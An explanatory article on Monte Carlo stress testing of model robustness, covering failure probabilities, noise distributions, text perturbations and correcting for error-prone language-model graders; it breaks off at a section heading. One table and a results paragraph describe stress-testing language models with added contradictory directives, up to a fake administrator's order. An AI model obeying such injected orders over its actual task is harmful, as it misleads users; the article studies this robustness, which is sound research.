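# Monte Carlo stress testing of model robustness: estimating failure rates from sampled perturbations

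## What a Monte Carlo stress test measures

A Monte Carlo stress test estimates how often a machine-learning model fails when its input changes slightly at random. Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity from random samples instead of calculating it exactly. Researchers have run such tests on image classifiers, text-to-image generators and models that analyze tissue slides.

Suppose an image classifier, a model that assigns one label to each picture, correctly labels a photograph of a cat. A tester adds a little random noise to the photograph, runs the classifier on the result and records whether the label is still "cat". The tester does this 1,000 times, with new noise each time. If the label changes in 12 of the runs, the estimated failure rate for that photograph under that noise is 1.2%.

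### The procedure

1. Choose a model and one input with a known correct output, and check that the model gets the unaltered input right.
2. State the *perturbation distribution*, the probability law that generates the random changes, including the largest change it allows.
3. State what counts as a failure. For a classifier this is usually any label other than the correct one.
4. Draw N perturbations independently from the distribution, apply each to the original input and run the model on each result.
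5. Count the failures, divide by N, and report the result together with N and the distribution.

A *perturbation* is a change to an input that should leave the correct output unchanged. Adding noise to a photo of a cat does not count if the noise is heavy enough to hide the cat, because "cat" would no longer be the correct output.

The check on the unaltered input keeps predictions that are stable but wrong from counting as successes, as when a classifier labels a cat a dog both with and without noise. For this reason, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, averages its sampling results only over correctly classified inputs. The paper also reports that an earlier study's code appeared to count misclassified inputs.

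The tester needs to run the model but not to see inside it. The sampling tool that Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) describe in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* assumes only that the tester can draw independent samples. The approach also works for models that predict a number, not just classifiers. Levene and Harris (2026) test such models in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*. Because these models have no label to change, Levene and Harris record the mean squared error under random noise and estimate a level that the error stays within 95% of the time.

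### Norm and radius

A model receives an image as a list of numbers, three colour values for each pixel, usually rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1. A perturbation is a second list of the same length, which the tester adds to the first. A *norm* is a rule for measuring the size of that second list. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. If a perturbation raises one colour value by 3/255, lowers another by 4/255 and leaves the rest unchanged, its ℓ2 norm is 5/255 and its ℓ∞ norm is 4/255.

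The *radius* is the largest permitted size of a perturbation in a stated norm. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) tests on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, with radii of 4/255 and 8/255 in ℓ∞, and of 1.0 and 2.0 in ℓ2. These numbers mean little without the norm. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing each value by 4/255 gives a perturbation exactly at the smaller ℓ∞ radius, but its ℓ2 norm is about 6.1, about three times the larger ℓ2 radius.

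The radius sets the maximum size of a perturbation, and the perturbation distribution determines how often each perturbation within that limit is sampled. A uniform distribution makes them all equally likely, but other distributions favour some over others.

### The failure probability

A Monte Carlo stress test estimates the *failure probability*, p, which is the chance that a perturbation drawn from the stated distribution makes the model fail on a given input. The usual notation follows *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) and starts from a *score*, a number that shows how close an output is to failure. A score of zero or above means failure. For a classifier, the score is the model's highest output for any wrong label minus its output for the correct one. If a network gives the correct label, "cat", 7.1 and the strongest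 wrong label, "dog", 5.4, the score is −1.7 and the network passes. If noise raises "dog" to 7.3 and leaves "cat" unchanged, the score is 0.2 and the network fails.

Write x for the input, δ for a perturbation, q(δ) for the density of the perturbation distribution and s for the score. The *indicator function* **1**[·] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

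$$p = \int \mathbf{1}[\,s(x+\delta) \ge 0\,]\; q(\delta)\, d\delta .$$

In words: go through every possible perturbation, keep the ones that cause failure and add up their probability. For a realistic network nobody can do this exactly, since the failing region has no simple formula and the integral runs over as many dimensions as the image has values. *Plain Monte Carlo* replaces the integral with an average over N independent draws:

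$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,s(x+\delta_i) \ge 0\,] .$$

For the cat photograph, the sum contains 12 ones and 988 zeros, so the estimate is 0.012. Another 1,000 draws might well give 9 or 16 failures, even though the true p is the same.

*Probabilistic robustness* is one minus the failure probability p, an estimated 98.8% here. Some authors report p instead. Baluta and colleagues call it "adversarial density", and Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, call it "probabilistic vulnerability". When the possible perturbations form a discrete set, as with typing errors in a text prompt, a sum replaces the integral.

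An input's failure probability depends on the distribution from which perturbations are drawn. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, therefore give a separate figure for each kind of image damage. Their smaller network correctly labelled 90.68% of undamaged colorectal tissue images. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% under changes in colour saturation and 40.20% under motion blur, a difference that a single figure for "robustness to corruption" would have hidden.

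### Four questions about robustness

A model has *worst-case robustness* on an input if no perturbation within the radius makes it fail. The failure probability instead measures how often perturbations within the radius make it fail. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a guide to the field, distinguishes four questions that researchers ask, and only the last in this table concerns the frequency of failures.

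| Question | Form of the answer | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Does a failing perturbation exist within the radius? | Yes or no | Logical solvers |
| How large can the radius be before a failing perturbation exists? | A distance, the safe radius | Analysis of the outputs the model can reach |
| Which perturbation within the radius maximises the model's loss? | One perturbation | Gradient attack |
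| What share of perturbations drawn from a stated distribution fail? | A probability | Random sampling |

The *loss* measures how far the model's output is from correct, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. A *gradient attack* is a search for a perturbation that causes failure, guided by the derivative of the loss with respect to the input.

The exact safe radius determines whether a failing perturbation exists at any smaller or larger radius. A single failing perturbation, whether found by a gradient attack or a random draw, proves that the model lacks worst-case robustness at that radius. Neither an unsuccessful attack nor 1,000 harmless draws can prove that no failing perturbation exists. Knowing that one exists, or how far away it lies, does not reveal how common such perturbations are, although the failure rate is zero if there are none.

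A model can lack worst-case robustness on an input and still have a very low failure probability. Suppose a perturbation changes three colour values, each by one of 1,000 equally likely amounts, and the model fails on exactly one of the one billion combinations. The model is not worst-case robust on this input because a failing perturbation exists, but its failure probability is only one in a billion. A test with 1,000 draws has about one chance in a million of hitting the failing combination, so it will almost always find no failures.

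Whether this matters depends on where the perturbations come from. If they are independent camera noise, a camera taking 30 pictures a second of the same scene would produce the bad combination about once per year of continuous running. An attacker who can work out the combination can produce it on the first try. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) describe such cases as deterministically unstable but "probabilistically stable". They consider them dangerous wherever performance is critical, because the classifier looks excellent in testing.

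Rare failures of this kind occur in real networks. Webb and colleagues took a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide and tested it against 500 properties that other researchers had specified for formal checking. Of these properties, 172 could be violated. Plain Monte Carlo with ten billion draws found violations of 164 and missed the other eight. Multilevel splitting, a method that estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger conditional ones, found violations of all 172.

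A model with a larger safe radius can still fail on a larger share of perturbations, as Baluta and colleagues illustrate with a drawing of two classifiers. For a numerical example, suppose the perturbation is a single number drawn uniformly from −10 to 10. Model A fails whenever the number is more than 4 away from zero, so its safe radius is 4 and its failure probability is 60%. Model B fails only between 1.00 and 1.01, so its safe radius is 1 and its failure probability is 0.05%. Model A is the better choice against attackers who can move the input by at most 3, but Model B is better against random noise across the whole range.

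### Two meanings of "adversarial perturbation"

In a Monte Carlo stress test, the tester draws perturbations at random from the set an attacker would be allowed to use, typically everything within a given radius that is still a valid image. In the attacks familiar from security research, an optimiser chooses the perturbation instead. A gradient attack, for example, keeps adjusting the input in whatever direction raises the loss. Random sampling involves no search for failures, and most draws may be harmless.

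Some papers also use the word "attack" for random perturbations. Sutton and colleagues report "random attack susceptibility" for images they perturbed with random noise, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* defines "attack success probability" as the integral above. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*, a method for testing text-to-image models, say that perturbations called "attacks" need not be malicious and may be sensor noise or ordinary human error.

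A network can be robust in one sense and not in the other. *PRBench* includes a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Under uniform random perturbations of radius 0.03, the network kept the correct label in 97.64% of cases on average, but under a 20-step gradient attack its accuracy was 0%. The first figure is an average over random draws around correctly classified images, while the second is the share of all test images that the network still classified correctly after the attack. To interpret a claim such as "robust to 98% of adversarial perturbations", a reader therefore needs to know how the perturbations were produced and what the 98% is a share of.

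Rossolini presents both definitions and argues that an attack's success generally doesn't justify conclusions about the risk from random noise. This reasoning is sound, because a successful attack identifies one failing direction but doesn't show how much of the surrounding space also fails.

### From verification to a probability

The probabilistic measure grew out of formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system satisfies a specification. For a neural network, verification determines whether any input in a given set violates a given property. One standard test case is a network that gives steering advice to an unmanned aircraft, where violations correspond to events that cause collisions.

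Webb and colleagues saw two drawbacks in the yes-or-no format. A single counterexample doesn't show how robust the network otherwise is, and proving that no counterexample exists can require an infeasible amount of computation. They gave the example of a network that identifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network is unlikely to be free of errors, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to sell. For that decision, Webb and colleagues proposed estimating the probability of a violation and comparing it with an acceptable level of risk.

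In their framework, a failure probability of exactly zero corresponds to a verified network. They acknowledge that the match is imperfect, because failing inputs can exist and still have zero probability under the distribution, just as a single point on a line has zero length. Sampling can only support the claim that the failure probability is below some small threshold, not that it is exactly zero.

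Verification has since moved to larger networks, but it still gives the same kind of answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks on an image network with 138 million parameters, and some of these tasks allow perturbations of all 150,528 colour values in the image. For each task, a tool can prove the property, produce a counterexample or return no answer. More complicated designs still have to be simplified first. The competition's vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered test images correctly.

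Webb and colleagues wrote that when an effective adversary chooses the inputs, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. Their measure, the probability of a counterexample, suits inputs that arise by chance, and it is only as informative as the distribution used to model those inputs.

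## Specifying the test: which perturbations, and what counts as failure

The failure probability depends on the perturbation distribution and the definition of failure, so the tester has to fix both before drawing samples.

### Recipes for random noise

Let d be the number of values in the input, r the radius, and g a list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Testers commonly add one of these kinds of noise:

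| Distribution | How to draw the perturbation δ |
|---|---|
| Uniform in the ℓ∞ box | Draw each entry independently and uniformly between −r and r |
| Uniform on the surface of the ℓ2 ball | $\delta = r\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$ |
| Uniform inside the ℓ2 ball | $\delta = r\, U^{1/d}\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$, with U uniform between 0 and 1 |
| Gaussian | $\delta = \sigma g$, with σ the chosen standard deviation |

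Both ball recipes start from normal draws because the density of g depends only on its length, which makes every direction equally likely. Dividing g by its length keeps only the direction, and the factor U^(1/d) then sets the distance from the original input. A ball of radius tr has t^d times the volume of a ball of radius r, so a uniform draw must land within distance tr with probability t^d, as it does when the distance is rU^(1/d). Multiplying by U without the exponent would put half of all draws within half the radius and make the test much milder.

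Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so a tester who uses it should report σ, or cut the noise off at a radius and report both σ and the radius.

The perturbed image must still be valid, so the tester usually clips it, setting colour values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Clipping never enlarges a perturbation, but it weakens the test on pictures with a lot of pure black or white. In an image made up only of zeros and ones, clipping cancels about half the entries of a uniform box draw and shortens its ℓ2 length by about 29%. For the ℓ∞ box, the tester can instead draw each new value uniformly from the part of its permitted interval that lies between 0 and 1. This keeps the perturbation at full length but brightens black areas and darkens white ones on average.

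### What high dimension does to a random draw

In a disc, where d is 2, half of all uniform draws lie within 0.71 radii of the centre. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072. The median draw from its ℓ2 ball lies 0.5^(1/3072), or 0.9998, radii from the centre, and only about one draw in 26 trillion lies within 0.99 radii. Sampling inside the ball is therefore practically the same test as sampling on its surface, and the result describes perturbations of almost exactly the maximum size.

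Draws from the ℓ∞ box also have a nearly constant ℓ2 length. The square of a uniform entry averages r²/3, so a draw with d entries has a length near r√(d/3). For CIFAR-10 this is 32r, with a standard deviation of less than 1% of that length. The corners of the box, where every entry is at its limit, are 55.4r from the center, much farther out than random draws reach.

These formulas allow a rough comparison between norms. A uniform draw from the ℓ∞ box of radius 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.0, the same as a draw from the ℓ2 ball of radius 1.0. However, no entry of the box draw exceeds 8/255 in magnitude, while the ball draw has a typical entry of 4.6/255 and a largest entry of about 17/255.

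A run at one radius tests essentially one size of noise, so it reveals little about smaller perturbations. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021) recommends robustness curves, which plot a model's performance against the size of the perturbation. A tester who wants a single number that covers many sizes can instead draw each perturbation's radius at random from a stated distribution.

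### The same radius under three distributions

Even with the radius fixed, the result depends heavily on the distribution. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 perturbations around each correctly classified test image and repeated the exercise with uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. For the ResNet-18 that they trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, the average share of draws that kept the correct label was:

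| Radius (ℓ∞) | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 97.64% | 96.16% | 96.04% |
| 0.08 | 76.19% | 61.88% | 60.98% |
| 0.10 | 61.65% | 44.20% | 43.24% |
| 0.12 | 47.07% | 30.60% | 29.79% |

The choice has little effect at radius 0.03 but changes the result by 18 percentage points at radius 0.1, so "robust to random noise of radius 0.1" is an incomplete description of a test unless it also states which choice was made.

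Much of this gap probably comes from the amount of noise rather than the shape of the distribution. If the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation equal to the radius r and the code clipped each entry to within the radius, its ℓ2 length would be about 0.72r√d, against 0.58r√d for uniform noise. Gaussian noise at radius 0.08 and uniform noise at radius 0.1 would then both have a length of about 3.2, and the network's results for them are almost equal, at 61.88% and 61.65%. The Laplace figures fit the same pattern. A tester who compares distributions should therefore report the typical ℓ2 length of the draws as well as the radius, so that readers don't mistake an effect of the amount of noise for an effect of the distribution's shape.

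The sensitivity also varies between networks. For a ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained on the output of gradient attacks, the three figures at radius 0.1 all lie between 94% and 97%.

### When the distribution is unknown

Sometimes a tester can measure the real distribution, for example by photographing the same scene repeatedly with the camera that the system will use. Often nobody has such data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, propose to replace the single distribution q with a set 𝒫 of admissible distributions and to report the lowest probabilistic robustness that any of them produces:

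$$\mathrm{NPPR}(x) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \; \Pr_{\delta \sim q}\big[\text{the model is correct on } x+\delta\big].$$

Here inf is the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum whenever a minimum exists. The measure never exceeds the probabilistic robustness under any distribution in the set, and it never falls below worst-case robustness, counted as 1 if the model has it on that input and 0 if not. If the set contains every distribution, including those that put all their probability on one perturbation, the measure equals worst-case robustness, because if any perturbation causes a failure, the distribution that always produces it brings the measure to 0. The measure's usefulness therefore depends on how the set is restricted.

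In practice, Wang and colleagues search among mixtures of a few bell curves. A small neural network sets the mixture's centres, spreads and weights, in most versions using the image's features or its correct label as input. Each draw from the mixture is a coarse pattern, which the method smoothly enlarges to the image's size and squeezes into the permitted radius. Training adjusts the mixture over 50 passes through the training images to push the classifier towards wrong labels. The researchers then fix the mixture and obtain the estimate from an ordinary Monte Carlo test, with fresh draws on the test images.

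For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, the search lowered probabilistic robustness to 76.29%. The same network scored 97.21% under uniform noise and 95.28% under Gaussian noise, and a standard suite of attacks reduced its score to 0%. The search took a little over a minute per pass on one graphics card, or about an hour in total.

The method still assumes a known norm and radius, and it requires the classifier's gradients, which plain sampling does not. Wang and colleagues describe the distribution as learned from data, but the data are images and the classifier's responses to them, not recordings of real noise. The distribution is therefore a pessimistic scenario, and there is no evidence that cameras or users would produce it.

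The search also doesn't guarantee the lowest value. Wang and colleagues show that the best mixture of a few bell curves can only match or exceed the true minimum, because such mixtures are a restricted family, and the search may not find the best mixture. They also prove that a distribution that may adapt to each image can do at least as much harm as one that all images share. In their experiments with seven bell curves, however, the adaptive version did less harm, with an estimate of 84.17% against 73.25% for the shared one. Across all the versions they tried at this radius, the estimate for the same network ranged from 36.92% to 85.36%. The lowest figure came from searching directly in the space of full-size images. They left this method out of the main experiments because training was unstable and the method hardly extends to larger images. It is safest to conclude from such an estimate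 that at least one distribution within the radius is this harmful, and that worse ones may exist.

### Rotation, blur and other transformations

Adding noise is a poor model of a tilted camera or a smeared lens, so the tester instead draws a transformation's parameter, such as a rotation angle or blur length, and applies the transformation to the whole image. A rotation test might draw the angle uniformly between −10 and 10 degrees. Zhang et al. (2022), in *PRoA*, call such changes functional perturbations and use samples to bound the probability of failure under them, without access to the network's internals.

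The radius now has to refer to the parameter, because pixel norms give misleading sizes. Shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some colour values by 1.0, the largest possible amount, although the picture looks the same. With a single parameter, one run also covers both small and large perturbations, since half of uniform draws between −10 and 10 degrees are smaller than 5 degrees in magnitude.

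The tester must still check that the perturbation doesn't change the correct output. A handwritten 6 rotated 180 degrees becomes a 9, and enough blur makes any digit unreadable. The tester can set the permitted range by having people label a sample of transformed images without seeing the originals.

*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* also distinguishes changes to the recorded signal from changes to what is being recorded. For a speech system, a tester can add Gaussian noise to a recording of a phrase, or have a person repeat the phrase with different levels of background noise. The second approach costs more but doesn't depend on a mathematical model of the noise.

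Results for noise do not carry over to transformations, even when the noise estimate is deliberately pessimistic. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, Wang and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 kept 92.26% of its correct labels under Gaussian noise and 53.20% under the most harmful distribution their search found. Motion blur at the lowest severity reduced its accuracy to 33.78% of the original value. Blur can change colour values by far more than the 16/255 that the search allowed, so even the search's pessimistic estimate was too high for blur.

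### Perturbing text

For text, the tester samples from a discrete set of edits, because there are no colour values to adjust. To simulate typing errors, for example, the tester can replace each letter, independently and with probability 2%, with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard. A prompt of 200 letters then contains four errors on average, and about 1.8% of the draws contain none. The edits must leave numbers unchanged, because turning "12 apples" into "13 apples" is a tiny edit that changes the correct answer.

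Reordering sentences also sometimes changes the meaning. Swapping the two sentences is harmless in "Ana has six pens. Ben has four." but not in "Ana has six pens. She gives half of them away." Paraphrasing is even harder, because no simple formula generates all the rewordings of a sentence. Testers commonly use another language model to write paraphrases, and then need a way to discard those that changed the problem.

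Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, built such a procedure around 100 school mathematics problems, each with one numerical answer. A language model generated altered versions in seven families, at five levels of severity. Six of the families leave the correct answer unchanged:

| Family | Change to the problem | What increases with severity | Versions admitted |
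|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic variation | Paraphrase | How far the wording departs from the original | 573 |
| Input quality | Misspellings, corrupted characters and words | Density of errors | 751 |
| Structure and format | Layout and delimiters, same words | Amount of disruption | 818 |
| Context interference | Irrelevant but plausible sentences | Number of sentences and how well they blend in | 605 |
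| Context load | On-topic padding | Length | 737 |
| Conflicting instructions | Added directives that contradict the task | Explicitness, from a mild hint to a fake administrator's order | 600 |

The seventh family makes the problem unanswerable, for example by removing a necessary number, so the correct response is to refuse or point out the defect. This is not a perturbation as defined here, because the correct output changes.

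Every candidate had to pass several automatic checks, which Golsefid calls gates. One check confirmed that the numbers needed for the answer were still there. For four families, a language model then judged whether the new text logically entailed the original. Another model-based check looked for changes of meaning in paraphrases and misspelled versions, and confirmed that added sentences were irrelevant, inessential or contradictory, as the family required. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed (about 79%). Without the gates, the rejected candidates would have made up more than a fifth of the test, and a model could have been marked wrong on some of them for a correct answer.

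Severity also needs a check, because a generator asked for a heavy paraphrase may return a light one. Golsefid therefore assigned the level by measurement. For most families, the measure is the share of the character sequence that changed. If the original and the new version have 100 characters each and 90 of them match in order, the change is 1 − (2 × 90)/200, or 10%. A version written for level 3 but measured as level 2 counted as level 2 in the results. This measure captures only the surface of the text, so meaning needs separate checks.

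Golsefid tested four language models, all released in 2025 or earlier, and recorded the level at which each model's accuracy first fell below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. All four fell below this threshold under conflicting instructions, but none did under paraphrase. With irrelevant sentences added, GPT-4o-mini fell below it at the first level, while the other three stayed above it up to the fifth. An average over all perturbation families would have hidden these differences. It would also have depended on the mix of perturbations. Accuracy across all families falls sharply at level 5, mainly because that level contains the unanswerable problems with an impossible premise.

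Gates turn the procedure into a form of rejection sampling, in which the tester draws candidates and keeps only those that satisfy a condition. The surviving versions follow the generator's distribution, restricted to whatever passes. The failure rate therefore applies only to that generator with its prompts, settings and gates, and another tester needs all of these to reproduce it. Golsefid published the prompts, the thresholds and the finished set of tests. The gates rely partly on language models and can make errors, which Golsefid lists as a limitation, recommending that a sample be compared with human judgements. If 2% of the admitted paraphrases had a different correct answer from the original, a perfectly robust model would appear to fail on 2% of them.

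### Changed label or wrong label

For a classifier, a failure can mean that the perturbation changed the predicted label or that the predicted label is wrong. *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (2022) uses the first definition and measures robustness as the probability that the prediction stays the same. This definition doesn't require the correct label, so a tester can apply it to unlabelled images from a system in use. However, a classifier that gives every image the same label gets a perfect result.

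On inputs that the model initially gets right, the two definitions agree, because any change produces a wrong label. They diverge on the rest. Suppose a network gets 900 of 1,000 images right and keeps the correct label in 95% of draws around them. Around the other 100 images it repeats its original mistake in 80% of draws, moves to the correct label in 10% and makes a new mistake in 10%. The same test then supports four different figures:

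| Rule for inputs the model already gets wrong | Reported robustness |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 95.0% |
| Count an unchanged label as a success | 93.5% |
| Count a correct label as a success | 86.5% |
| Give them a robustness of zero | 85.5% |

*PRBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, leaves these inputs out and so measures how often noise spoils a correct prediction. The reader also needs the accuracy on unaltered inputs to see how many predictions the figure covers. A different rule divides accuracy under perturbation by the original accuracy. Wang and colleagues used it for image damage, and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 scored 100.11% under changes in brightness. A ratio above 100% is possible because the network classified some images correctly only after the change.

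When a model's output is not a label, the tester needs a threshold. For a network that predicts a steering angle, the score could be the absolute error minus a tolerance of 2 degrees. If the correct angle is 3.0 degrees and the network outputs 5.4 under noise, the error is 2.4, the score is 0.4 and the draw counts as a failure. Golsefid accepts numerical answers within 0.1% of the correct one. For the unanswerable problems, Golsefid used a scale: 1 for a response that rejects the question, 0.75 for one that only signals uncertainty, 0.25 for one that stays on topic without addressing the defect, and 0 for a confident answer. The mean of these marks is not a failure probability. To estimate one, the tester must decide whether 0.75 counts as a pass, and should do so before seeing the results.

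### Free text and the model's own randomness

A language model usually samples each token of its answer from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a tester asks the original question and a reworded version once each and the answers differ, the rewording may not be the cause.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, deal with this by comparing two sets of answers:

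1. Draw k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the perturbed prompt.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
3. Collect the similarities between pairs of answers to the original prompt. These show how much the model varies by itself.
4. Collect the similarities between each original answer and each answer to the perturbed prompt.
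5. Measure how far apart the two collections are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has a fixed maximum. The result is the effect size.
6. Shuffle the 2k answers, split them at random into two groups of k, and recompute the effect size. Repeat this B times.
7. Count how many shuffles gave an effect at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by B + 1.

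The last number is the *p-value*, the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the perturbation has no effect. It is unrelated to the failure probability p. With k = 20, there are 190 similarities in step 3 and 400 in step 4. If 11 of 999 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (11 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.012.

Shuffling is valid because, if the perturbation has no effect, all 2k answers come from the same distribution and their order carries no information, a property called exchangeability. The procedure has to shuffle the answers rather than the similarities, which aren't exchangeable because each answer contributes to many of them. Shuffling reuses the same 2k answers, so it needs no further calls to the model.

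Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a health question and added an instruction to act in a certain role. They expected medical roles such as doctor or nurse to leave the answers unchanged, and roles such as comedian or child to shift them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect at the 5% level, while five of the eight tests with other roles did. For Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, three medical roles had significant effects and none of the other roles did. Across all nine models, 7 of the 36 tests with medical roles were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about two. Anyone who runs many such tests should lower the significance threshold, most simply by dividing it by the number of tests.

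With few answers, the test can miss a real effect, and it can only detect differences that the embedding captures, so a high p-value does not show that the perturbation is harmless. Rauba and colleagues found that longer prompts made changes harder to detect and that results depended on the embedding. A low p-value does not establish a failure either, because a comedian's phrasing may differ from a doctor's while the medical advice stays the same.

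To decide whether a shift is a failure, the tester has to specify which perturbations should change the answer. Rauba and colleagues did this with patient records. A different name should not change the recommendation, but a cholesterol level that moves the patient into another risk group should. The model therefore fails if the test detects a change after the first perturbation or no change after the second. The test still gives one result per perturbation and doesn't measure the share of answers that are wrong. To estimate that share, someone or something has to grade each answer.

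### When the grader makes mistakes

For large samples the grader is often another language model, and its errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers to perturbed prompts and 100 of them (1%) are real failures. The grader flags 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. It therefore flags 90 real failures and 495 good answers, 585 in total. The apparent failure rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flagged answers are good.

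A standard correction reverses this arithmetic. Let TPR be the true-positive rate, the share of real failures that the grader flags, and FPR the false-positive rate, the share of good answers that it flags. Then

$$\text{flagged share} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot p + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p), \qquad \hat p = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}} .$$

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it in this form for failure rates. In the example, the estimator gives (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is the true rate.

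*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a language model that judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. The model recognised 87.1% of matching pairs and wrongly accepted 3.2% of the others. With these error rates, the correction lowers a raw figure of 5% to 2.1% but leaves 20% unchanged. False positives distort low rates most because nearly all the items are then negatives.

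The tester has to estimate the two error rates from answers that people have checked, and the correction is very sensitive to them. If the estimate of the false-positive rate in the example were 4% instead of 5%, the corrected failure rate would be 2.2%. At 6% it would be slightly negative, which in practice means zero. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. In the notation used here, with n graded answers, m₀ checked good answers and m₁ checked failures, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

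$$\frac{\dfrac{s(1-s)}{n} + (1-\hat p)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0} + \hat p^{\,2}\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2},$$

where s is the flagged share. With 200 checked answers of each kind, the square root of this is 1.8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 1.0% give or take 1.8 points. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the middle term. Grading another million answers would barely help, and neither would checking more failures. The tester needs more checked good answers, or a grader with fewer false alarms. Lee and colleagues accordingly recommend a small pilot sample to decide how to divide the checking between the two kinds.

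A tester who only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit can convert the limit instead of the estimate, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does with the same equation. With the error rates above, a limit of 2% real failures corresponds to a flagged share of 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.02, or 6.7%. The observed 5.85% is below that, but the tester still has to allow for sampling error in the flagged share and both error rates.

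The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in the checked sample and in the test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one calibration for several models depends on this assumption. In a stress test, misspelled or padded prompts may confuse the grader as well as the model, so the checked sample should include answers to perturbed prompts at the severities used in the test.

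A grader can also miss failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader, used on agents that carry out transactions in conversation, that detected only about 20% of known failure patterns and reported no failures on one batch. That 0% alone sets no upper limit on the true failure rate, because the grader would report the same figure whether the agents never failed or it missed every failure. Only independent human checks can distinguish these cases, and they must include answers that the grader passed.

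## How many samples one input needs

The test on the cat photograph produced 12 failures in 1,000 draws, an estimated failure probability of 1.2%. The likely error of that estimate depends on the number of draws and on p. The number of draws needed depends on how the tester will use the result.

### The error of a failure count

Each draw produces a failure with probability p and a pass with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the number of failures K in N draws follows the binomial distribution:

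$$\Pr(K=k)=\binom{N}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{N-k}.$$

Score a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. A single draw then has mean p and variance p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent draws add up, so K has variance Np(1 − p). The estimate is K/N, and dividing by N divides the variance by N². The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. Dividing it by p gives the *relative error*:

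$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},\qquad \text{relative error}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} .$$

For the cat photograph, substituting 0.012 for the unknown p gives a standard error of 0.34 percentage points and a relative error of 29%. Four times as many draws would halve both.

When p is small, 1 − p is almost 1 and the relative error is close to 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, however many draws that requires. If p is 0.0001, the formula gives N = 0.9999/(0.0001 × 0.1²), or 999,900 draws.

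The formulas require the draws to be independent. Software can violate this unnoticed. For example, if eight parallel processes start from the same random seed and each draws 1,000 perturbations, the 8,000 draws contain only 1,000 different perturbations.

The result is also specific to the software configuration. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, describe a tool that tests whether compiling a network for faster execution changes its predictions. When they ran a small digit classifier on the same perturbed images in batches of 256 and one at a time, 4 of 25,088 decisions differed. That share, about 0.016%, is negligible if p is 1% but not if p is 0.01%. The tester should therefore run the model with the settings it will have in deployment.

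### Estimating p within a fixed margin

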